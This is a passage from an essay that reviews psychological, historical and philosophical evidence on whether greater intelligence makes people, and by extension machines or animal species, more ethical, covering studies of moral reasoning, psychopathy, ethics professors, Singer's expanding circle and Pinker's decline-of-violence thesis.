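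Intelligence should help most with noticing moral problems and judging them. If a care home plans to cut its staff to two carers, a clever manager will more easily foresee that they cannot lift a resident who has fallen while another is choking. It is less obvious that she will care more about either resident, and her intelligence will also help her write a convincing memo in favour of the cut.

### Noticing

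There is little good evidence on whether intelligent people notice moral problems more often. The review describes a Spanish study by Sastre-Riba and Camara-Pastor, who compared 21 children of high ability with 23 of average ability, all aged eight to ten. The abler children seemed more ethically sensitive. But a professional had judged which children were able without using a standardised intelligence test, and the questionnaire measured attitudes to human rights, which is not quite the same as noticing a moral problem unprompted.

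A case the review takes from the psychologist John Gibbs suggests that noticing another person's side may depend on habits people can learn. Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre, swore at a staff member who tried to inspect his bag. He was afraid of losing the photographs of his grandmother that were in it. His peers understood this but pointed out that he had not considered the staff member's side at all. She was following the rules on contraband and had given him no reason to think she would take the photographs. Mac didn't need a higher IQ to see this once someone drew his attention to it.

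### Judging

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral reasoning by interviewing people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, not the choice they favored. At the lowest of his six stages, people worry about punishment. At higher stages they appeal to the approval of others or to the law, and at the top they appeal to principles such as the equal worth of every life. Rest's Defining Issues Test replaces the interview with a list of considerations, which people rate and rank by importance.

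Early researchers were confident that clever children would do well on such measures. In 1941 Wiggam wrote that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence, but according to the review, he did not say which tests of character he relied on. Later results are mixed. Karnes and Brown found that gifted children reached a fairly high stage of reasoning earlier than their peers. Narvaez found that pupils with high academic ability tended to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, but ability did not consistently predict scores. In a study by Shumsky, highly intelligent children outscored those of average intelligence on two of the four parts of a moral judgement interview, but older children of average intelligence outscored younger, highly intelligent children on those parts.

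Beißert and Hasselhorn gave intelligence tests to 129 German children aged six to eight and told them four stories about a child who did something wrong, such as stealing another child's sweets. The more intelligent children gave no better reasons why the act was wrong, and were no more likely to expect the wrongdoer to feel bad about it. This may be because the stories were simple. Nearly every six-year-old can understand what is wrong with stealing sweets, whereas the standard tests of moral reasoning use harder and less realistic dilemmas.

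According to the review, many studies also equate giftedness with intelligence and do not explain how the gifted children were identified. A modest link between intelligence and scores on moral reasoning tests is still plausible, at least in older children. But these tests require people to follow abstract arguments, so able people would probably score higher even if they were no wiser about right and wrong. The nursing home manager might give top-stage reasons about Heinz and still cut the night staff.

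#### Sacrificing one to save five

Intelligence might also affect people's moral judgments. Psychologists often study these judgments with *sacrificial dilemmas*, which ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. Accepting the sacrifice is the *consequentialist* answer, because it judges the act by its results, while refusing is the *deontological* answer, which gives more weight to rights and duties. According to an influential theory, people refuse because of a fast emotional reaction and accept after slower deliberation. If so, people who are better at deliberating might accept more often.

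In *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in three studies with 675 people. Belgian students solved as many of 45 logic problems as they could in 12 minutes, and Americans recruited online took a ten-word vocabulary test. In two of the studies, participants rated how appropriate each option was in ten dilemmas. The third study compared cases such as torturing someone to stop a bomb with others such as torturing someone to stop him vandalising a bus stop, which helps separate concern for results from mere tolerance of harm.

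Across the three studies, the correlation between intelligence and consequentialist judgement was −0.02. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that the evidence favoured no link over the expected positive link by about seven to one, although other reasonable starting assumptions gave ratios between about three to one and 200 to one. They found no clear link between intelligence and deontological judgement either.

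Some earlier studies had found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test accepted the sacrifice more often. The correlation was 0.39 in a study of 41 people but between 0 and 0.15 in three later samples of about 250 to 320 people. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that any real link comes from people's willingness to think further rather than their ability to do so. Similarly, when Corgnet and colleagues had students divide money, reflection scores predicted kindness at low cost to the giver, and scores on the Raven test added little to the prediction.

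Philosophers disagree about these dilemmas, so the result doesn't show that intelligent people judge badly. It does bear on the argument from moral truth, according to which better minds will find the right answers. If intelligence helped people find them, we might expect intelligent people to lean towards one side, whichever is correct. They did not, at least within the range of ability in these studies. But the dilemmas were imaginary and covered only one kind of moral question. Bostyn and colleagues allow that ability might matter more for other kinds, such as how much we owe to strangers.

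### Reasoning towards a convenient answer

People often want a particular answer before they start thinking. The nursing home manager wants the cut to be harmless because she wants the bonus. Intelligence would protect the residents if it made her more honest with herself, but it might only help her find better excuses.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested about 1,100 Americans with a problem that most people get wrong at first glance. In one version, it concerned a skin cream:

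| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. People did better without the cream, but many participants noticed that 223 was the largest number and concluded that the cream worked. As expected, participants with better number skills were more likely to answer correctly.

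Other participants saw the same numbers, but labelled as showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues switched the column labels for some people, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it. Skilled participants now did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most skilled. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when they dislike the easy answer.

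This result, which suggests that greater ability can make people more biased, has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans. The original result also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who has read ten studies showing that gun bans fail has good reason to check an eleventh that seems to show the opposite, and she is more likely to find the mistake if she is good with numbers.

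The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked some American students whether the United States should ban a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and asked others whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. The students were more willing to ban the German car, and the more intelligent students showed this bias about as strongly as the rest. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed many such experiments and found that intelligence had very little to do with how much people favoured their own side.

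Intelligence therefore seems to give people little protection against this kind of bias, even if it does not make the bias worse. That matters for the treatment of the weak, because an equal will usually object to being misjudged, but the residents of a nursing home may be too frail or confused to tell the manager that her memo is wrong.

### Being moved

Studying psychopathy is the most direct way to test whether intelligent people care more about others. Psychologists use the word for a cluster of traits that includes callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. People have these traits to different degrees, so no sharp line separates psychopaths from everyone else.

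People have learned from films and novels to imagine the psychopath as a genius like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. The idea has a clinical source in Hervey Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which shaped the modern concept of psychopathy and listed "good intelligence" among the psychopath's features. But psychiatrists may have remembered clever and charming patients more readily, so their impressions are not reliable evidence of how intelligent psychopathic people usually are.

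*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. More psychopathic people were very slightly less intelligent on average, so a person two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ of about 98. In the published version, intelligence correlated at −0.13 with both antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on persistent rule-breaking, and conduct disorder, a similar diagnosis in children. Children with oppositional defiant disorder, who are angry and disobedient, were slightly more intelligent than average, with a correlation of 0.06.

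Other analyses also find little sign that clever people are more malevolent. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, found no consistent link across 48 samples between mental ability and psychopathy, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) or Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). The review left out prisoners, children and psychiatric patients, which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues consider a serious gap. But clever offenders may avoid prison, so it is useful to know that clever psychopaths do not turn up in large numbers outside prison either. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) gathered 143 studies of the same three traits. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online psychological tests, reports that the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the first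 review and from −0.06 to 0.08 in the second. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs were less sadistic, with a correlation of −0.24, and less narcissistic, but no less Machiavellian.

Some people are both brilliant and psychopathic, as expected when the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is near zero. If the two traits were normally distributed and independent, about 520 people per million would be more than two standard deviations above average in both. At a correlation of −0.07, about 340 would be. A large country would have thousands of such people, and anyone who met one would probably remember it.

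#### What this means for Railton's argument

If moral learning and other learning depend on each other, as Railton suggested, people who feel little for others should also tend to have trouble learning. The total psychopathy score is a poor test of this because it mixes lack of feeling with traits such as charm and impulsiveness. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also analysed the components separately and found that one was associated with higher intelligence and another with lower intelligence.

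The *affective* component covers callousness and lack of empathy and remorse. It correlated with intelligence at −0.16, the direction Railton's argument predicts. But someone two standard deviations more callous than average would still have an expected IQ of about 95, well within the normal range. If caring about others were essential to general learning, the difference in IQ should be much larger. The *interpersonal* component covers superficial charm, lying and manipulation, and it correlated with intelligence at 0.14. People who score high on it seem to be slightly more intelligent than average, as we would expect if keeping a lie consistent takes some intelligence.

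*Intelligence and Moral Development* describes research by Anderson and colleagues on people whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal language and intelligence but never learned moral rules or social conventions. Some shoplifted or were sexually aggressive, and punishment did not change their behaviour.

These patients show that a person can score normally on intelligence tests without having learned to be moral. A defender of Railton could reply that the patients' failure to learn from punishment was a learning problem that the tests didn't detect. This is a fair reply, and it leaves open the weaker view that people need some of the same abilities to learn morality and to get along in society. But it gives little reassurance about machines, because an agent that had the patients' test scores and could also learn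 from punishment would be better at avoiding it without having to care about anyone.

### Acting: the ethics professors

A person can judge correctly and care, yet still fail to act. Ethics professors are a good test case because they spend their working lives on moral questions, while professors in other fields are probably about as intelligent. We could therefore learn more about moral reflection than about intelligence from any difference in conduct between the two groups. Hall hoped that a machine could absorb all of moral philosophy, and ethics professors know more of it than almost anyone.

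*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes several studies of how ethicists behave. In one, Schwitzgebel checked library catalogues for fairly obscure philosophy books. Among the books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. At philosophy conferences, researchers counted how often audience members talked during a lecture, slammed the door or left cups behind, and found no reliable difference between ethics sessions and others. Speakers in ethics sessions were also no more likely to have paid the conference fee.

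Schwitzgebel and Rust also compared individual professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Some of the figures below come from their survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They took the voting figures from official records, and tested replies to students by sending professors more than 3,000 emails that looked as if undergraduates had written them.

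| What they measured | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast per year (records) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a student's email (test) | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Last spoke to their mother over 30 days ago (own report) | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Registered as an organ donor (own report) | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible (own report) | 13% | 14% | 10% |
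| Gave at least 3% of income to charity (own report) | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Ate a mammal's meat at their last evening meal (own report) | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The clearest gap is in charity, where ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers but about as much as professors in other departments. But in a direct test, Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for a completed survey, and only philosophers outside ethics became detectably more likely to reply.

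When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures, they counted bad conduct in 20.8 per cent of observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of observations of other philosophers. The margin of error for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Many of the measures are trivial, such as whether someone left a paper cup behind, but a large moral benefit from studying ethics should still have appeared somewhere. The measure most relevant to unequal power is whether professors answered students' emails, because a student can do little to a professor who ignores her. Ethicists did slightly better on it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

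#### Strict opinions, ordinary conduct

Ethicists held stricter opinions. Sixty per cent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. They also lived up to their own standards no more closely than other people did. Across all the issues, opinions and conduct correlated at 0.20 among ethicists, 0.24 among other philosophers and 0.16 among other professors. Compared with other professors' views, ethicists' views about voting were a better predictor of whether they voted, but their views about how much people should give to charity were a worse predictor of their own giving.

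Professors were also poor judges of their own behaviour. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that those who said they answered at least 98 per cent of students' emails had answered only about 64 per cent of the researchers' emails. Some of the messages may have gone to spam folders, but an honest person who thinks of herself as conscientious can also forget the messages she never opened.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think their findings challenge the idea that explicit reasoning strongly influences moral opinion and conduct. There are other explanations for the findings. People who find morality difficult may be drawn to studying it, in which case ethicists might have behaved worse without their training. Professors in other departments may also think hard about right and wrong, even though they don't study ethics professionally.

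#### Replications and the exception of meat

In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schoenegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) ran a Chinese version of the survey and received 368 replies. Ethicists were again similar to the other groups on most issues, but 76 per cent said they paid their academic society's fees, compared with about 43 per cent of the others. They also reported eating less meat than professors outside philosophy and giving a larger share of their income to charity than other philosophers did. These results are weak evidence of better conduct, because they rest on what professors said about themselves and only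 8 per cent of those who received the survey replied. Moral conviction is also unlikely to explain why ethicists ate less meat, since only five of the 368 respondents thought that eating it regularly was wrong.

Experiments with students show more directly that ethical argument can change behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer gave some students in large philosophy classes an article on the ethics of meat, a 50-minute discussion and an optional video, and gave others similar material about charity. They then examined receipts from campus restaurants. *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, reports that in a study of more than 1,000 students, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent among those who had studied meat. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer extended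 the work to 730 more students, half of whom also watched a video with footage from factory farms.

Reflection can therefore change behaviour, but a fall of three percentage points is small, and discussion with friends or sympathy for the animals on screen may have contributed as much as the argument did. It is also unclear why eating meat should be different from voting or answering emails. *Why do ethicists eat their greens?* (Sneddon, 2020) examines eleven psychological explanations. One simple possibility is that people choose what to eat several times a day and can act on a new conviction at the next meal, with little effort and without needing anyone's permission. A nursing home manager who wants to refuse her boss's order has a much harder task.

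### Nuremberg and Wannsee

People often cite the Nazi leaders as evidence that intelligence does not make anyone good. In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 of the defendants awaiting trial at Nuremberg, and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). They averaged about 128, which would put the typical defendant in roughly the top 3 per cent of the population. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Julius Streicher, who had published a violently antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

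The scores need careful interpretation. Gilbert tested the men in prison, while they were on trial for their lives, using an American test he had adapted for Germans. The highest scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht at 143, was one of three defendants the court acquitted. The men had also reached the top of a government, an army or a large organisation, which is difficult without ability, so their average probably reflects how people reach such positions more than how they become murderers.

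The Wannsee conference is a clearer example of able people planning a great wrong. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at a villa outside Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them held doctorates, several in law. A doctorate is not an intelligence test, and many German officials of the time had one. But these men could certainly follow a moral argument, and some had studied justice for years, so a lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain what they did. Their ability made them more dangerous, because organising murder across a continent took skilled lawyers and administrators.

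Cases like these show that high human intelligence does not necessarily make a person good. Anyone who replies that the officials at Wannsee were not intelligent enough has to explain what greater intelligence would have shown them that their education had not.

The same cases cannot refute a tendency for smarter people to be more ethical, because a list of clever criminals does not show how many equally intelligent Germans refused to take part or resisted, or how less intelligent Germans behaved when they had the same opportunities. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and decency correlated at 0.2 in a country of 70 million people. About 1.6 million of them would have an IQ above 130, and about 25,000 of those would still be among the least decent 5 per cent of the population. A criminal government that looked for able and willing officials would need only a small fraction of those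 25,000.

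## Whether better reasoning has improved human morality over time

The lawyers at Wannsee show that people can reason well and still do terrible things. But reasoning might still improve morality over generations, as people pass on their arguments. In 1750 slavery was legal across much of the world, and now no country lets people own slaves. Hall thought humanity had improved mostly because we had become smarter. If he was right, a machine that reasoned far better than we do might reach within hours the moral conclusions that took us centuries.

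### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on cannot tell where she will end up. The first people to count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and irrational numbers. Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way from the instincts of social animals, which help their relatives and return favours.

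Suppose a woman in an early tribe takes nuts that others have gathered but objects when anyone takes hers. Her neighbours ask why the two cases differ. She can't answer that she gains from one and loses from the other, because nobody else has reason to accept that. She might say instead that the best warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she says this only because she fights well, she has committed herself to giving other good warriors the same share and to taking less when her own skill fades.

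Singer argues that this practice leads to *equal consideration of interests*, the principle that each person's interests count as much as the similar interests of anyone else. Other principles also treat everyone alike, such as "never lie" or "everyone should look after himself". Singer argues that if people defend such a rule by saying it benefits everyone, they are already giving weight to everyone's interests. If they merely like the rule, their preference deserves no more weight than other people's. They could also say that the rule is true regardless of what anyone wants, but in 1981 Singer found such truths too mysterious to accept.

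The same reasoning applies beyond the woman's own tribe. She has accepted that benefiting herself or her village does not justify taking from her neighbours. To be consistent, she must also accept that benefiting her tribe does not justify taking from another tribe, since her tribe is one among many, just as she is one person among many within it. Singer concludes that the circle of concern should expand to all humans and then to every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

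Singer finds signs of this expansion in history. Plato urged Greeks not to enslave other Greeks in war, though he still let them enslave foreigners. Authorities in many parts of Europe used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. France abolished this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. It soon limited the change to people whose own countries gave foreigners the same rights, then dropped that condition in 1819. Singer also points out that Confucius, Rabbi Hillel and the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* all offer versions of the rule that we should treat others as we would like to be treated.

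### Where the argument can be refused

The woman had to give her neighbours a reason because she lived among them and they could demand one. A tribe doesn't have to justify itself to people it can easily defeat. Singer quotes a biblical law that let Israelites buy foreigners as permanent slaves but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. Israelites could have defended this law to each other, but hardly to the foreigners. Singer accepts that the need for public justification would not by itself extend ethics to outsiders, and he attributes that extension to people's dislike of inconsistency.

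But someone can favour her own group without being inconsistent. She might hold that every nation should put its own people first, and expect foreigners to do the same. Singer admits that the individual version of this view, that everyone should pursue their own interests, is consistent, but he asks why a group would adopt a principle that might be disastrous for its members. A powerful nation might adopt the national version because it expected to win.

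In a 2011 afterword, Singer withdrew part of his argument. It is a fact that a person's interests are one set among many, but it is a value judgement that they are no more important than anyone else's. Someone who rejects moral truths cannot claim that this judgement is true, and so cannot treat equal consideration as the default. Singer had become more sympathetic to moral realism, but he also accepted that a person could recognise a reason to save ten children by giving to Oxfam and still not be moved to give. The argument from moral truth has the same gap between knowledge and motive.

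People feel uncomfortable when they notice that their beliefs conflict, and Singer thinks this discomfort can motivate them. But they can also relieve it by adopting a convenient belief or not thinking about the subject. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), he describes asking students whether they should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it means muddying their clothes and missing a class. They all say yes. The New York Review of Books observes that the principle behind that answer seems to require us to do much more for hundreds of distant children, which most of us are unwilling to do.

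A determined hypocrite can argue impartially in public to impress people and follow her own interests in private without being inconsistent. Singer admits that this is a coherent way to live, but thinks most of us have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to bear it. The con artist who robbed the widower seems able to live this way. If sympathy stops the rest of us, then reasoning alone has not produced the concern for others that Singer hoped to explain.

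Singer also suggests that evolution didn't eliminate people who made sacrifices for strangers, as it should have, because the ability to reason and the ability to see why strangers matter are essentially the same. But he reports that 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and says that many of them undoubtedly reasoned as well as some of the donors, so they may well have seen why strangers matter without acting on it.

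### Pinker and the rise in test scores

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave Singer's idea an empirical form in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence has declined for centuries. *The Decline of Violence*, an article in *Reason* magazine, notes that a couple of hundred years ago slavery was widespread and people accepted the beating of wives and children. One of Pinker's several explanations for the decline is that people became better at reasoning. According to the website Big Think, he holds that abstract thought helps people step back from their own viewpoint and consider questions in universal terms, which leads them to avoid violence.

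His evidence includes the *Flynn effect*, the rise in intelligence test scores in many countries over the twentieth century. Average scores don't show the rise because test makers regularly reset the average to 100. According to Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, a person of average intelligence today would have scored 130 by the standards of a century ago, a gain of two standard deviations, or about 3 points a decade.

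Scores for general information, arithmetic and vocabulary rose only slightly. The large gains came in matrices, where people complete abstract patterns, and in similarities, where they say what two things have in common. A farmer asked about a dog and a rabbit might say that dogs chase rabbits, but the test rewards the answer that both are mammals. The causes of these gains are still disputed, and Big Think mentions better education, better nutrition and a world that increasingly rewards abstract thought.

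These gains seem to reflect a particular habit of thinking in categories that people acquired. People cannot have become so much more intelligent in every way, because the average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's norms. That is low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, and nobody thinks half the population was disabled then. This explanation is still consistent with Pinker's argument, because he believes that habit is the one that matters for morality. He calls the resulting moral improvement a "moral Flynn effect".

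Reason's article defends the idea with an analogy: people who learned to class dogs and rabbits together as mammals also learned to class black and white people together as human. But people who can think in terms of "humanity" can also use abstract categories to exclude others, such as "inferior races" or "class enemies". In the twentieth century, governments killed millions of people they had sorted into such categories.

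#### Linking the scores to moral change

Even a modest link between intelligence and good conduct could matter greatly across a society. Suppose the two correlated at 0.2, that higher intelligence caused the better conduct, and that the gains in test scores had the same effect. A rise of two standard deviations in intelligence would then raise average conduct by 0.4 standard deviations. If conduct followed a bell curve, the share of people behaving as badly as the worst 2.3 per cent had before would fall to about 0.8 per cent. If those people committed most of the violence, a small improvement in average conduct would prevent a lot of it.

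All of these assumptions are open to doubt. Bostyn and colleagues found almost no link between intelligence and judgements about sacrificing one person to save several. Rehren and Blunden cite this work in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), where they object that the Flynn effect may be little evidence of how often people reason about morality or how much that reasoning changes their minds.

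Rehren and Blunden also examined the wider evidence that moral progress happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. Much of it comes from experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, which are a poor guide to how people came to reject slavery. In one experiment, the order in which people read two dilemmas changed their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a tiny shift compared with coming to see slavery as an outrage. Most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on moral judgement. Small changes might accumulate over a lifetime, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people long enough to find out.

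Historical evidence doesn't settle the question either. To show that better-informed reasoning improved people's morals, researchers would need to find that the same individuals, and not just their country as a whole, became both better informed and more tolerant, that the knowledge came first, and that nothing else caused both changes. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress in this direct way.

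It seems more plausible that better reasoning has improved morality indirectly. A few people may reason their way to a new view and persuade others, who change the law and teach the view to their children. Most people who now condemn slavery never had to work out for themselves that it was wrong. If moral progress happens this way, it fits the upbringing version of the claim better than the idea that intelligent minds arrive at good values on their own.

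The timing also weakens the test scores as evidence. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and the United States abolished slavery in 1865, before modern intelligence tests existed. The two world wars came while scores were rising. Pinker can reply that reasoning had been improving since the Enlightenment, but the twentieth-century scores still cannot explain the earlier reforms.

Test scores have also stopped rising in some countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell by a few points. The fall also appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had children could not explain it. Norway still legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, which we would not expect if test scores closely drove moral change. However, values may take decades to respond to a change in ability, and a few points may be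 too little to matter.

### Whether war has declined

Many people regard the absence of another world war since 1945 as the clearest sign of progress. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dispute this using records of 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people between AD 1 and 2015. They found that wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps varied widely. If such wars strike at random at that average rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is

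e^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52.

A sixty-year peace would then be at least as likely as not. Cirillo and Taleb say the data don't show whether large wars have become less likely.

Part of the dispute is about how to count war deaths. Pinker measures them as a share of the people alive at the time, which makes ancient wars look much worse. The table uses Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates.

| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
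|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China (220–280) | 38 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China (755–763) | 13 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3% |

The share of the population killed in war is the right measure of an ordinary person's risk of dying in one. But it would be odd to say that people had become kinder if that share fell only because the population grew while the number killed stayed the same. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb say the true toll of the An Lushan rebellion could be a tenth of the usual estimate. Even when they adjusted for population, they found no reliable evidence of a decline. With deaths scaled to the population of 2015, the average wait for a war that killed at least 5 million people was 35 years, and the chance of a sixty-year gap would be about 18 per cent.

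A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a record that misses one can make the past look more peaceful than it was. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the average in the historical record. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo recalls that the historian Henry Thomas Buckle thought in 1858 that even a hasty reader could see war steadily declining, but the First World War began 56 years later.

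The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no general decline in how readily states use force against each other or in how deadly wars become once they start, although states began fewer conflicts after the Cold War.

Pinker has replied that he was describing the past and did not promise that the trend would continue. Schneier on Security's *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017) accepts his long-term trends but warns that they cannot be used to predict whether next year will be better than this one. Pinker's case also rests on homicide, which historians estimate fell at least tenfold in western Europe between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. A decline in everyday violence is therefore much better established than a decline in war, which is where one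 powerful group can do the most harm to another.

### Other causes of progress

Better government could explain much of the fall in homicide. Where courts reliably punish murderers, people have less need to avenge their relatives and more to lose by killing. Trade also gives neighbours a reason to keep each other alive. Pinker counts both government and trade among the causes of the decline. Designing courts and markets took reasoning, but they work by making violence against people's interests, so they would have less effect on an agent too strong for any court to punish.

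Wealth may also change people's attitudes without making them better at reasoning. Rehren and Blunden suggest that in prosperous times, people may worry less about themselves, and so both care more about other groups and learn more about them. Education and social pressure could also make people both more knowledgeable and more tolerant.

Weak groups have sometimes won better treatment by gaining power. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt, and many colonies gained independence partly by making it expensive to rule them. The British ban on the slave trade is better evidence for Singer's view, because enslaved Africans had no votes in Parliament and little power over those who did. But Rehren and Blunden note that one explanation of the abolitionists' success is that they persuaded Britons to see slavery as a stain on British honour. People can give up cruelty to protect their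 self-respect as well as out of concern for the victims.

#### Able societies that excluded people

Educated societies have often excluded whole groups from moral concern. Singer notes that less than two hundred years before he wrote, some Europeans still treated Africans as a resource, and many English settlers in Australia hunted Aboriginal people as pests. Critics have blamed the Enlightenment for racism, slavery and genocide. Pinker replies that these crimes are as old as civilisation, and that the Enlightenment was when people first singled them out as evils to abolish.

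This is a fair reply to the charge that the Enlightenment invented these crimes. But people in the same societies went on committing them long after others had explained why they were wrong. Sauer (2025) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought the twentieth century showed that an entire nation that considered itself civilised could disintegrate morally at any time. Modern industrial farming also shows that people can extend their concern to more humans while treating vast numbers of animals worse.

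### The dispute over enhancement

Persson and Savulescu (2008) argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* that drugs or other technologies that improve reasoning could be dangerous without a matching improvement in people's motives, which challenges the case for using them to make people behave better. Greater intelligence speeds up science, and science gives small groups more powerful weapons. It is also easier to do great harm than great good, since one person with a bomb can kill thousands, but hardly anyone has the chance to save that many at once.

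Their worry holds even if intelligence makes the average person kinder. Suppose 10,000 people are capable of making a weapon that could destroy a city, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding to use one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent. If enhancement makes ten times as many people capable of making such a weapon but halves each person's chance of deciding to use one, the yearly risk rises to about 39 per cent.

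The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning and education are still the best way to improve conduct. He argued that racists usually hold false beliefs about the people they despise, and that evidence can correct these beliefs. He also feared that technologies that directly alter our emotions might take away our freedom to do wrong, and with it much of the value of choosing to do right. He added that we need all the intelligence we can get to deal with disease and climate change.

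Harris is right that some cruelty comes from mistaken beliefs. But people often hold a false belief because it suits them, and Stanovich and colleagues found that intelligence did little to stop people favouring their own side. A slave owner who learned that his slaves were as clever as he was would still have had a financial reason to keep them. Harris's proposal works best for people who already want to treat others well but are wrong about the facts, while Persson and Savulescu are more convincing about people who know the facts and don't care.

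### What human history can show about other minds

People bring sympathy to their moral arguments. Singer's afterword describes experiments in which babies as young as five months preferred a puppet that returned a ball to one that ran away with it. Babies also prefer faces of the race they know best from as early as three months, yet many people grow up to reject racial discrimination. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks reasoning must have helped them overcome that early preference. If so, reasoning helped people who already cared about some others to care about more of them, and did not have to create that care.

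Singer expected rational, social beings even in a remote galaxy to move towards impartial standards, though he allowed that the obstacles might be much greater for some than for humans. The word "social" is important because humans had to justify themselves to each other as a result of depending on each other. Superintelligent machines might justify themselves to each other and still feel no need to justify anything to us, much as the Israelites did not have to defend their law to the people they bought.

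Human history is also a single case, because societies have traded with, conquered and copied one another for thousands of years. Test scores, schooling, wealth and state power all increased in many of the same countries during the twentieth century. Even if moral progress is real, we cannot rerun the century with only intelligence increased to see what effect it would have had.

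## Brain size and kindness within animal species

Human history is a single case, but evolution has produced thousands of species with very different brains. If more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical whatever their origin, more intelligent species should generally treat their own kind better than less intelligent ones do. Animals are a useful test of this idea because nobody has taught them ethics. But researchers first have to work out which species are more intelligent, and no single test suits animals as different as dolphins and crows.

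### Comparing intelligence across species

The most common measure is brain size. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms and a human's about 1.35, so if only weight mattered, sperm whales would be far more intelligent than we are. Large animals have large brains partly because they have more muscle to control and more skin to feel with. The psychologist Harry Jerison tried to correct for this with the *encephalisation quotient*, or EQ, which compares an animal's brain with that of a typical mammal of the same body weight. With both weights in grams,

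EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^(2/3)).

An EQ of 2 means that the brain is twice as heavy as expected. The table uses rough typical weights.

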